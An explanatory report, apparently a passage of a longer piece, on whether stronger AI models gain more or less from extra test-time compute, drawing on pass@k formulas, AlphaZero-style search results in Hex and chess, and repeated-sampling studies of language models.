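# Do Stronger AI Models Gain More or Less from Extra Test-Time Compute?

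## What does it mean for a stronger model to gain more from test-time compute?

*Training compute* is the computation developers use to adjust an AI model's parameters (the numerical weights of the network) on large amounts of data. *Test-time compute*, also called inference compute, is the computation the trained model uses to produce each answer.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses rough formulas for the compute needed to train and run a language model. Training takes 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments in which the model reads and writes text. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² operations to train, while a thousand-token answer takes about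 2 × 10¹³. The developer could generate three billion such answers before they took as much compute as the training run, so there is plenty of room to use a hundred or a thousand times the usual amount on one hard question.

Training compute and test-time compute can both raise performance, but how they interact is less clear. Suppose a laboratory lets all its models try each problem a hundred times instead of once. The extra attempts widen the gap between the best systems and the rest if the strongest models improve most, and narrow it if the weak models do. Experiments have found both results. Part of that disagreement is real, and part comes from loose terms, since models can be stronger for different reasons and a gain that looks large on one scale can look small on another. Here, a *base model* is a trained model before anyone adds test-time compute, and one model is *stronger* than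 another if it does better at one ordinary attempt.

### Ways to spend compute, and ways to get stronger

Test-time compute, as used here, does not change the model itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it on this basis from test-time learning, in which the system updates some of its internal state as it works. Extra search, checking or tool use typically leaves no lasting change after the system gives its answer.

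A model can use extra test-time compute in three main ways. The simplest is *parallel scaling*, in which the model writes several complete answers independently and a rule picks one, such as the most common answer (majority voting) or the program that passes the most tests. *Serial scaling* puts all the extra tokens into one longer attempt, so the model can build on and correct its earlier steps. Guided search combines these approaches. A controlling program keeps several unfinished answers, scores them, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Search needs a *verifier* to assess whether an answer is right or on track, which can be a test suite, a proof checker, a trained scoring model or the language model itself.

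Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe nearly the same three families and object to treating them as one interchangeable budget, because they fail in different ways. A line of reasoning that starts from a misconception recovers only if the model later revises its own steps. Independent attempts keep alternatives open, but more candidates mean more wrong answers that a flawed verifier can accept. A search can discard a good partial answer before the model has finished it. Hariri and colleagues define a *scaling curve* as the average score a procedure reaches at each budget, and they point out that this definition doesn't require the curve to rise.

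Extra test-time compute sometimes lowers a model's score. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave five low-cost models up to four times the budget of one answer on 100 programming problems. Each model wrote three candidate programs, then judged which to submit. The average score was 8.6 percentage points below that of a single answer, mostly because the judging step often returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues replayed the same candidates with a rule that kept the first available program in such cases, the average score was 3.6 points above that of a single answer. A poor result from extra compute can therefore reflect the procedure used to select an answer more than the model itself.

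Developers can also make a model stronger in several ways. They can add parameters, which increases the compute needed for each token, or train a model of the same size on more data, which takes more training compute but leaves the compute per token unchanged. They can also use reinforcement learning, a further stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. This is the usual way to make a *reasoning model*, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Such training can change how a model uses additional tokens as well as how often its ordinary attempt succeeds. For this reason, Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, warns against treating the success of long reasoning in specially trained models as evidence that longer output would help every model.

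A newer release usually combines several of these changes, and it may not have used more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* describes a prominent case, though the comparison covers only the final training run and leaves out the experiments that led up to it. If GPT-5 gains more than GPT-4.5 from long reasoning, it would be a mistake to attribute the newer model's larger gain to a larger training run.

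### Complements, substitutes and exchange rates

Training compute and test-time compute are *complements* if more of one raises the gain from adding the other. They are *substitutes* if more of one lowers that gain. Checking this takes four scores: a weak and a strong model, each with a small and a large test-time budget. The quantity of interest is

A stronger model gains more from extra test-time compute than a weaker one if this difference is positive: (strong model's score with the large budget − its score with the small budget) − (weak model's score with the large budget − its score with the small budget).

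If extra compute lifts the weak model from 30% to 40% and the strong one from 60% to 80%, the strong model's gain minus the weak model's is +10 points, so strength and test-time compute are complements over that range. If the strong model rises only from 60% to 65%, the difference is −5 points and they are substitutes. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference of differences to decide whether two kinds of help for a coding agent reinforce or replace each other.

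In principle, a stronger model could gain either more or less from extra test-time compute. A better base model may produce more varied and promising candidates, write better intermediate steps and judge its own work more accurately, so each extra token helps more. But it also solves more problems on the first try, which leaves fewer for a second try to fix. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, makes the first argument and also notes that a small model is easier to run many times on a fixed budget. Theory alone doesn't establish which effect should be larger.

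A different quantity often gets mixed up with this one. The *exchange rate* is the amount of test-time compute that makes up for a given cut in training compute at equal performance. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a measured case on GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To reach a score of 70%, a model in one band of training compute needed about 111,000 inference tokens. A model with ten times less training compute needed 1.6 million, roughly 14 times as many. (The ratio in operations is smaller if the less trained model also has fewer parameters, since each of its tokens then costs less.)

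When people say that test-time compute "substitutes" for training in such a trade, they are using the word in its everyday sense, which does not imply that the two are substitutes in the sense defined above. For example, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), a paper on the diminishing advantage of large budgets, adopts a popular hypothesis on which inference compute both substitutes for training compute and multiplies it. Performance then depends only on the product of the two, so doubling one and halving the other leaves it unchanged.

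Suppose the score is the product of training compute and test-time compute. With one unit of each, the score is 1, and doubling test-time compute raises it to 2, a gain of 1. With two units of training compute and one of test-time compute, the score starts at 2, and the same doubling raises it to 4, a gain of 2. The better-trained model gains more, so the two kinds of compute are complements, even though a developer can offset halving one by doubling the other.

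Emadi uses the same product to show that complementarity depends on the score scale. Replacing the score g with −1/g changes no ranking, because whatever scored higher before still scores higher. But the four scores become −1, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.25, so doubling test-time compute now adds 0.5 for the less trained model and 0.25 for the better trained one. The complements have become substitutes, although only the scale has changed. The exchange rate stays the same, since two systems that tied before still tie. Emadi concludes that anyone who reports complementarity has to name the score scale, and that it is often more useful to compare the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance.

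That advice is sound for someone dividing a compute budget. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the split that minimizes total compute from only the rate at which training compute can replace inference compute. If ten times more training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten, the developer should use equal amounts for each. If about three times more training compute gives the same saving, two thirds of the total should go to training. The calculation doesn't depend on which model gains more points. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, however, the trade works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and gives diminishing returns beyond it.

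Sometimes extra test-time compute does not make up for a weaker model within the budgets tested. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether language models can judge the methodological soundness of machine-learning research. Every model became more accurate with more test-time compute, but Claude Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings. This ranking does not show whether Opus 5 gained more or fewer points from added effort than those models did.

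Yang and colleagues also found that the model that gained more still finished behind. On their programming problems, GLM-5 rose from 66% with one answer to 81% with the better of two, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stayed at 99%. GLM-5 gained 15 points more from the extra compute but finished 18 points behind, at sixteen times the cost of a single answer from Flash. A buyer should look at the finishing scores and the cost, but the gains show how the gap between models changes as budgets grow. The share of problems solved is a reasonable scale for measuring those gains as long as each solved problem is worth about the same.

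### One problem and many attempts

The simplest case already contains most of the trouble. Take one problem and a base model that solves it with probability p at each attempt. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k, or *coverage*, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats pass@k at small k as a measure of how readily a model succeeds, and at large k as a measure of which problems it can solve at all.

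The formula depends heavily on its assumptions, as Zhao, who proves it as a lemma, acknowledges. More attempts don't help if they all repeat the same mistake, and coverage overstates how often a user gets a right answer if nobody can tell which attempt was correct. In Emadi's example, with p = 0.2 and ten attempts, coverage is 89%, but a selector that finds the correct candidate 65% of the time when there is one returns a right answer only 58% of the time. For now, we assume independent attempts and a perfect verifier.

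Now compare a weak model with p = 0.02 and a strong one with p = 0.20.

| Attempts | Weak model (p = 0.02) | Strong model (p = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 89.3% |
| 100 | 86.7% | nearly 100% |

Going from 1 attempt to 10 adds about 16 points for the weak model and 69 for the strong one. Going from 10 to 100 adds about 68 points for the weak model and 11 for the strong one. An experimenter testing these two models on the same problem would therefore report that the stronger model gains more from repeated sampling if they measured from 1 to 10 attempts, but less if they measured from 10 to 100.

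To see where the answer flips, write λ = −ln(1 − p). Then (1 − p)^k equals e^(−kλ), and

pass@k = 1 − e^(−kλ).

The number λ is a measure of strength that behaves well under repetition. It is close to p when p is small, and it comes to 0.020 for the weak model and 0.223 for the strong one. Attempts and strength enter the formula only through their product kλ. (This is the product from *Meek Models* again, with a score that levels off at 100%.)

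Suppose k grows by a small proportion, say 1%. Differentiating pass@k with respect to ln k shows that coverage rises by about 1% of

kλ · e^(−kλ).

The function x·e^(−x) rises until x = 1 and then falls. At a given number of attempts k, a larger λ therefore means a larger gain while kλ is below 1 and a smaller gain once kλ is above 1. When kλ = 1, coverage is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The stronger of two models gains more when both are below that coverage and less when both are above it. If the weaker model is below it and the stronger one above, which gains more depends on how far each is from the peak of the curve.

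A tenfold increase in attempts is made up of many such small steps. Between 1 and 10 attempts, the strong model's kλ rises from 0.22 to 2.2, which takes it over the peak of the curve, where each step adds the most. The weak model's kλ rises only from 0.02 to 0.20, well short of the peak. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the weak model's kλ rises from 0.20 to 2.0. This is almost the same range the strong model covered between 1 and 10 attempts, so the weak model's gain of 68 points nearly matches the strong model's earlier gain of 69. By then the strong model is far past the peak, where each step adds little.

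The ratio of the two λ values is 11, so the weak model needs 11 attempts for each attempt by the strong one, whether the target is 10% coverage or 99%. Even though this exchange rate is constant, model strength and extra attempts are complements at small budgets and substitutes at large ones.

Whether the weak model's 11 attempts use more compute than the strong model's one depends on why the strong model is stronger. If it has 11 times as many parameters, each of its attempts uses 11 times as much compute for the same number of tokens, and the two models reach any given coverage with equal test-time compute. If it is the same size but was trained for longer, its attempts use no more compute than the weak model's, so the weak model needs 11 times the test-time compute to reach the same coverage.

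### The answer depends on the measure

So far the gain has meant percentage points. Other measures of the same curves give other verdicts, and some of them never flip.

Another option is to measure the gain by the factor by which extra attempts reduce the failure rate. The failure rate after k attempts is e^(−kλ), so multiplying the attempts by ten divides it by e^(9kλ), which is larger for the stronger model at every k. From 1 to 10 attempts, the weak model's failure rate drops from 98% to 82%, a factor of 1.2, while the strong model's drops from 80% to 11%, a factor of 7.5. From 10 to 100 attempts, the weak model's failure rate falls by a factor of 6 and the strong model's by a factor of about 500 million. The strong model can gain at most 11 percentage points in that second step, but the reduction still matters to someone who needs a failure rate of one in a million rather than one in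 ten.

The weak model gains more in relative terms. Its success rate rises ninefold between 1 and 10 attempts, from 2% to 18%, while the strong model's rises 4.5-fold. Under the one-problem formula, the weak model also has the larger relative gain at every k.

The last measure is the factor by which the number of attempts must grow to raise coverage from one fixed level to another. By this measure all models gain equally, because reaching coverage q takes −ln(1 − q)/λ attempts, and λ cancels in the ratio. To go from 50% to 90%, the weak model must go from about 34 attempts to 114 and the strong model from about 3.1 to 10.3 (allowing fractions of an attempt), a factor of 3.3 for both. On a chart with a logarithmic axis for attempts, the two curves have the same shape, and the stronger model's lies further to the left.

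This ambiguity appears in data as well as algebra. In the programming tests of Yang and colleagues, each model wrote two programs and submitted the one that passed more of the public example tests. GLM-5's score rose from 66% to 81%, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 91% to 97%. The weaker model gained more percentage points, 15 against 6, but the stronger model cut its failures by a larger factor. GPT-OSS-120B went from 9 unsolved problems to 3, a threefold cut, while GLM-5 went from 34 to 19, which is less than twofold. Either model can therefore be accurately described as having gained more. The test had only 100 problems, each run once, so the drop from 9 to 3 is too small a count to support firm conclusions.

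Plugging a benchmark's average success rate into the one-problem formula overstates coverage, as Roberts and colleagues show. Problems differ in difficulty, and a second try adds little on those that a model always or never solves. If GLM-5 had had a 66% chance of solving each problem, two tries would have covered 88% of them, but it reached 81% in the results above.

The choice of measure can determine the answer regardless of the data. One of the two equations that Roberts and colleagues fit to their results treats the negative logarithm of pass@k as a sum of separate terms for parameters, training data and number of attempts. On that scale, the benefit of more attempts is the same for every base model by construction. When the logarithms are converted back into success rates, the terms multiply, so a stronger model gains more percentage points from the same increase in attempts. Their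 other equation models the success rate directly and does not build in either result.

Most experiments on this subject report percentage points, so "gain" means percentage points from here on unless otherwise stated. Studies that use a logarithmic scale, or measure the budget a model needs to reach a target, may reach different conclusions without contradicting those based on points.

### Floor, ceiling and the middle

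On a points scale, an apparent interaction between model strength and test-time compute arises almost automatically at the floor and the ceiling. At the floor, extra compute cannot help because the model never succeeds. If p, its chance of success on each attempt, is 0, then pass@k is 0 for every k. At the ceiling, extra compute can help only a little because the model already succeeds nearly every time.

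Current models provide examples of both a ceiling and a floor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 programming problems, so it could gain at most one more. GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next-80B solved none of 30 command-line tasks in an ordinary run, and again solved none when Yang and colleagues had them draft several plans, choose one and carry it out. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13 of the 30 in a single run, so at least 13 were solvable. The planning experiment is a weaker test than 30 fresh runs per task would be, because the models carried out only one plan each time, but its result is consistent with a floor.

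A model can fail to benefit from extra test-time compute for reasons other than a low success rate. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) presents a theoretical analysis in which more reasoning can lower performance when the training data do not sufficiently represent the skills a task needs. When that happens, the model needs different training rather than a larger test-time budget.

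Floor and ceiling effects bias comparisons in opposite directions. If a weak model is at the floor and a strong one sometimes succeeds, test-time compute will look like a complement to strength. It will look like a substitute if the strong model is at the ceiling and the weaker one has room to improve. Lyu and colleagues note that a limit on the score can produce substitution by itself, so any interaction between model strength and compute has to be interpreted in light of how close the scores are to the ceiling.

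They ran such a check on 194 programs that a small model, Qwen3-4B, had got wrong, asking six models to repair every one. The extra compute was a planning step of up to 2,048 tokens before the repair, and the score was the fraction of hidden tests that the repaired program passed. Planning raised the score by 0.131 for the weakest model, Qwen3-4B itself, and the gain fell steadily with model strength to 0.007 for the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Taken at face value, the results show that strength and test-time compute were substitutes.

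Strong models repair more programs unaided, so some of that decline must be a ceiling effect. Lyu and colleagues therefore looked again at the 24 programs on which all six models scored below one half without help. On these, the four weaker models gained 0.06 to 0.10 from the planning step, while GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about 0.03, which was not distinguishable from zero. The weaker models still gained more, but by a smaller margin. The sample is small, and the largest drop is between the Qwen models and models from other developers, which differ in much more than size. Within the Qwen family, where the main difference is parameter count, the gain fell only from 0.131 to 0.101. The ceiling effect seems to explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. A short plan may add little for a model that already works out a sound repair as it writes.

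If gains are small at the floor and at the ceiling, they must be largest somewhere in between, which is a third possible answer to whether stronger models gain more or less. Zhao draws this as a phase diagram with base skill along one axis. With a very weak base model, sampling mostly repeats failures. A middling model can reach some correct lines of reasoning, so extra compute helps a lot. With a very strong model, returns level off because it already solves most questions. The diagram is qualitative, and Zhao adds that a single model can be in the middle on competition mathematics, near the ceiling on simple factual questions and at the floor on long planning problems.

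The one-problem formula produces the same hump and shows where it peaks. Doubling the number of attempts raises a model's coverage from s to 1 − (1 − s)², a gain of s(1 − s). This gain is largest at s = 50%, where doubling lifts coverage to 75%. With a tenfold increase in attempts, the gain is largest for a model that starts at about 23% coverage, which rises to 92%.

These percentages refer to coverage at the present budget, so the peak of the hump moves as the budget grows. When the budget goes from 1 attempt to 10, a model that solves the problem in 23% of single attempts gains the most. From 10 to 100, the largest gain goes to a model that succeeds 2.5% of the time, and from 100 to 1,000, to one that succeeds about once in 400 tries, which most single-attempt benchmarks would record as a failure. Which models count as having "middling strength" therefore depends on the budget. If two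 models are both on the rising side of the hump, the stronger one gains more, which looks like evidence for complements. A budget large enough to put both on the falling side would make the same comparison look like evidence for substitutes. An experiment needs at least three levels of strength or a wide range of budgets to show the peak.

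## What do board games show about search and network strength?

Board games let researchers vary training compute and test-time compute separately. Programs built on the AlphaZero design have a trained neural network, which is the base model in this report's terms, and a search that uses the network to choose each move. Researchers can pair a weak network with a large search, or run a strong network with no search, and compare the results on the same scale.

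### How AlphaZero combines a network with search

AlphaZero is an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself, without examples of human play. Braun (2026) explains in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* that its network makes two predictions about a position. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, and the *value* estimates who will win. Without search, the program can play the move with the highest probability.

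With search, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, one position (or *node*) at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move a with the highest total of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of earlier passes through move a, and P(a) is the move's policy probability. N counts the passes through the position, n(a) counts those that took the move, and the constant c controls how widely the search explores. When a pass reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program adds that estimate to the averages along the path. The number of passes sets the test-time compute.

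Suppose c is 1.5, as in Braun's program, and the search has passed through a position 100 times. A move with a policy probability of 50% and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.12 on top of its average result. An untried move with a probability of 5% gets a bonus of 0.75. Results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, so the search will soon try the untried move unless its estimated result is much worse. The search can therefore still end up choosing a move that the network underrates.

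Training uses the same search. The program plays games against itself, then adjusts the network so that its policy moves towards the visit counts from the search and its value estimate moves towards the game's final result. The improved network makes the next round of searches better.

As with language models, a stronger network could gain either more or less from search. Its better policy and value estimates make each node more useful, but it also makes fewer mistakes for the search to correct.

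Researchers compare such programs with *Elo* ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. Player A's expected score against player B, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only the difference between ratings affects the expected score, so the zero point is arbitrary. Elo ratings also rely on players having a single order of strength, which they don't have in games such as rock-paper-scissors. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, note that Elo is a logarithmic scale. If strength is defined so that a player's expected score is their share of the two players' combined strength, adding 400 Elo multiplies a player's strength by ten. Gains in this section are in Elo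 unless otherwise stated.

### Ten times the training for fifteen times the search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the most direct measurement of the trade-off between training and search. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are simple, and a larger board makes the game harder without changing them.

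Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and training runs varied in length. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having each play 1,024 games against every other snapshot on the same board size, about 700 million games in total. MoHex, an existing program, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set its rating to zero, so all weaker players have negative ratings.

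In the main experiment, every snapshot searched 64 nodes per move. Jones found that the best rating at each level of training compute stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase, and levelled off at perfect play. The gains came from a mix of larger networks and longer training, whichever gave the best player for the compute.

Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes on the 9×9 board. Larger trees made the same snapshot substantially stronger. Ten times more training compute reduced the test-time compute needed to reach a given Elo by a factor of about fifteen, down to a minimum of a single-node search.

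On a chart with logarithmic axes for both kinds of compute, this means that the lines of equal Elo are straight and parallel. If they are also evenly spaced, Elo is a sum of two logarithmic terms:

Elo = 500 · log₁₀(training compute) + 425 · log₁₀(test-time compute) + a constant.

The 425 is calculated from the other two figures, not reported by Jones. A fifteenfold increase in test-time compute must add the same 500 Elo as a tenfold increase in training compute, and 500 divided by log₁₀(15) is about 425. For a given network, ten times the test-time compute means a tree about ten times larger, which under this formula adds 425 Elo whether the network is weak or strong. The two kinds of compute are therefore neither complements nor substitutes on the Elo scale, though they could be on another scale, such as the win rate against a fixed opponent.

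A tenfold larger tree adds the same Elo to every network only if the lines are evenly spaced as well as straight and parallel. Straight, parallel lines show only that Elo depends on a weighted sum of the two logarithms. If Elo rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as that sum grows, the larger tree will add different amounts of Elo to different networks.

Jones found that the rating of each 9×9 snapshot follows an S-shaped curve as its search tree grows. At 425 Elo per tenfold increase in nodes, going from 1 node to 512 would add about 1,150 Elo. But a network that already plays at −300 with one node can gain at most 300, because perfect play is rated zero. A network on the flat lower part of its curve also gains little until its tree is large enough to reach the steeper part. The stronger of two networks therefore tends to gain more near the bottom of the scale, about the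 same in the middle and less near the top.

### Why the two kinds of compute trade so easily

The exchange rate surprised Jones, who had expected a small amount of test-time compute to replace a much larger amount of training compute. In absolute terms, a search does use far less compute than training. Jones found that a network with about 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board, and evaluating one position with it takes about 500,000 operations. A 32-node search therefore takes about 16 million operations, while the largest training runs for that board used up to 10¹⁷. In a rough calculation for a network of this size, cutting such a run to a tenth saves 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, and it takes about 400 million moves for searches fifteen times larger to use up that saving.

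Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. A developer who expects to play few games should therefore train less and search more. The explanation accounts for why searching for a single move takes little compute, but not for why the exchange rate between training compute and search compute is steady.

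Part of the reason may be that AlphaZero's training consists largely of search. Neumann and Gros estimate that their programs ran about 2,000 network evaluations during self-play for each backward pass, the step in which training adjusts the network. This training stores the results of past searches in the network's parameters, so more training reduces the need to repeat similar searches later.

Jones also mentions a toy model, suggested by Paul Christiano, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute then wins two thirds of the time, close to what Jones observed in Hex, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence. In this model, extra compute produces more candidates, much as in repeated sampling. The model implies a gain of 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, somewhat below the 500 that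 Jones measured.

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to line up five tokens on a board with rotating quarters. Their fits imply a gain of about 220 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute for both games, less than half the figure for Hex. Neumann and Gros suggest that the difference could come from the games themselves or the shape of the networks, but they don't settle the question. As in Hex, the ratings stopped rising once the programs came close to the best possible play.

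### When a larger network gets the same search budget

A larger network uses more compute per node, so it can search fewer nodes when the compute for each move is fixed. In an appendix on Connect Four, Neumann and Gros gave fully trained networks of different sizes the same test-time compute per move. The smallest networks could search up to a hundred times as many nodes as the largest.

Among small networks, Elo rose steadily with size because the extra parameters more than made up for the reduced search. Beyond some size this trend no longer held, and that size was larger when the compute budget was larger. This suggests that network size and test-time compute are complements over this range, since a large network with enough compute for only two or three nodes chooses moves almost without search.

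Braun's more recent chess experiments used ratings on a scale set by Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine. Braun trained a network with 6.32 million parameters for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. He also trained a student network with about 470,000 parameters, 13.4 times fewer, on positions and search results saved from the larger network's training.

| Searches per move | Full network | Student |
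|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | – |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

Search added 1,593 Elo to the full network, but successive tenfold increases in search added less each time, at 469, 189 and then 137 Elo. The gains began to shrink well below the best known level of play, since the top of Braun's Stockfish scale is roughly 400 Elo above the network's highest rating. Part of this shrinkage may come from how Braun ran the larger searches, which evaluated 4 or 16 positions at once and so had to choose some of them before earlier results were available. The formula for Hex gives a constant gain per tenfold increase, a pattern that does not fit this network.

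Increasing searches from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the student, the weaker network, by 176 Elo and the full network by 137. Combining Braun's four published confidence intervals gives this 39-Elo difference a margin of error of roughly 105 Elo either way, so either network could have gained more.

Braun found the opposite difference at much smaller budgets. An earlier student with 1.33 million parameters trailed its teacher by 176 Elo when both had 25 searches per move, and by 258 when both had 250, so the stronger network gained about 82 Elo more from the same tenfold increase. Braun attributes this to deeper search amplifying the advantage of the teacher's better policy instead of correcting the student's errors. He cautions that the sizes of these gaps may not hold for the final network, because the student's training data were lopsided and the teacher had trouble converting winning positions.

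The two comparisons are consistent with stronger networks gaining more from extra search at small budgets but not at large ones. However, they involve different networks, and the second result is too imprecise to establish the reversal. A clean test would compare the same two networks across the whole range from 10 to 100,000 searches.

Braun also tested how much extra search a smaller network needs to match a larger one. A student about thirteen times smaller than its teacher needed 850 searches to match the teacher's 64, also about thirteen times as many, so the two played equally well for about the same amount of network computation. But the program also spends time managing the search tree, so in the time the teacher took for 64 searches, the student could run only 186, and it finished 166 Elo behind.

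The small network seems to need a larger multiple of the full network's searches to match it at higher ratings. Interpolation in the table suggests that the final student with 10,000 searches plays about as well as the full network with 330, a ratio of about 30. With 100,000 searches, it plays about as well as the full network with 780, a ratio of about 130. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the lines of equal Elo are not parallel in chess, unlike in Jones's Hex results. The student fell no further behind in Elo over this range, but it needed a larger multiple of searches to catch up because its own curve was flattening too.

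### Search against knowledge in older chess programs

Chess programmers debated a similar question for decades, calling it "search versus knowledge". Knowledge mostly meant a program's evaluation function, a formula that scored a position from features such as material and king safety. Programs used extra test-time compute to search more *plies* ahead, where one ply is a move by one player. Each additional ply multiplies the number of positions to examine.

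*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) starts from two extremes: a program with perfect knowledge needs no search, and a program that can search every line of play to the end needs no knowledge. Search and knowledge are therefore substitutes at these extremes, but the argument does not establish how they interact in the imperfect programs in between.

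Early evidence from chess suggested that deeper search did not have diminishing returns. In 1982, Ken Thompson had versions of the chess machine Belle play each other at different depths and found that each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo, with no sign of decline up to eight plies. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) report that a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent typically took about 80% of the points. But in Othello and checkers, each extra ply was worth less than the last. The researchers argue that returns diminish in chess too, though the programs' frequent errors hid the effect in searches of up to nine plies.

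Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, was not convinced by that argument and thought the older matches were too short to settle the question, since most had 16 to 80 games. He ran matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games in which the commercial program Fritz 6 played itself, with one side searching one ply deeper. The gain from an extra ply fell from 169 Elo for the seventh to 84 for the twelfth. Haworth (2003) recalculated the statistics and found stronger evidence for decreasing returns than Heinz had first reported.

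The deeper-searching version of Fritz 6 lost about as often at the greatest depths as at the shallower ones, but it won less often and drew more. Draws rose from 31% of games in the shallowest match to 52% in the deepest. A ceiling could produce this pattern if good play by both sides usually leads to a draw, since the deeper searcher would then have fewer mistakes to exploit.

These experiments vary the search and keep the evaluation function fixed, so they show that search has diminishing returns but not whether better knowledge raises or lowers its value. In 1990, Hans Berliner and colleagues varied both by testing Hitech, a strong chess machine, against Lotech, a version of it with much of the chess knowledge removed. According to Heinz's summary, Hitech gained 195 Elo per extra ply and Lotech gained 232, but with only 16 games per match, the difference was not statistically significant.

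*Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper* (Guid and Bratko, 2007) used many more positions but a less direct measure. Guid and Bratko had two programs, Crafty and Rybka, analyse more than 40,000 positions from world championship games and counted how often one more ply changed the chosen move. It changed less often for Rybka, which was rated over 250 points above Crafty. In positions that each program scored as level or slightly better for one side, the twelfth ply changed Crafty's move 23% of the time and Rybka's 19%. Guid and Bratko added a third program, Shredder, in a later journal version and again concluded that returns depend on the quality of the evaluation function.

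A program could switch back and forth between two good moves without playing any better, and a change by Rybka might be worth more than a change by Crafty, so this does not prove that search helps the stronger program less. The chess programmer Monty Newborn hypothesized that the Elo gain from each ply shrinks in proportion to the rate of changed moves. In these positions, that rate fell by 36% for Crafty and 34% for Rybka between the third ply and the twelfth. If Newborn was right, returns diminished by about the same proportion in both programs.

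### How far the results carry over to language tasks

Language models usually lack some of the advantages that make search reliable in board games. The rules of Hex or chess determine every legal move and the result of a finished game. A search can therefore test a doubtful move by working through the replies, and if it reaches the end of the game, it no longer depends on the network's evaluation. A language model writing a proof for a proof checker has a similar advantage, at least once the proof is complete, but a model giving medical advice does not, because nothing in the conversation establishes whether the advice was right.

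AlphaZero's network also learns from the same kind of search that it later guides. Its value prediction acts as a verifier for unfinished games and improves together with the policy. Pairing a language model with a separate scoring model may not bring this benefit, because the scoring model can stay the same while the language model improves.

The best possible result is known for 9×9 Hex, so Jones could tell when a player gained little because it was already nearly perfect. A set of exam questions also has a maximum score, but a model can reach it and still be far from perfect on harder questions of the same kind. Braun's chess network gained less and less from search even though better players existed, so a flattening curve does not by itself show that a system has reached the limit of a task.

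Researchers can test one prediction from Elo on language models. Suppose each problem is an opponent with a fixed rating, and a tenfold increase in test-time compute adds 425 Elo to every model, as in the Hex formula. A model that solves the problem 5% of the time would rise to 38%, one at 23% would rise to 77%, and one at 90% would rise to 99%. The middle model again gains the most percentage points, although all three gain the same Elo. The figure of 425 comes from Hex, and Jones warns that the smooth relationships there could reflect the game's simple rules. Experiments on language tasks are needed to measure how much language models gain and whether weak and strong models gain the same amount.

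## Do stronger models gain more from repeated sampling?

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a larger search tree is more attempts at the same problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) gave models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters up to 10,000 attempts per problem. These models are far weaker than current ones, but the study tested models of widely varying strength with the same procedure, and later researchers have reanalysed its public data several times.

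The study used five sets of tasks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and real software issues (SWE-bench Lite, with at most 250 attempts per issue). It compared the full range of models only on MATH (128 problems) and CodeContests (140 problems). The score is coverage, the result a user would get with a perfect verifier. Proof checkers and test suites are close to perfect verifiers. But someone with an ordinary word problem has no answer key, so coverage on MATH is an upper limit on what repeated sampling can achieve there.

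### Opposite answers from two benchmarks

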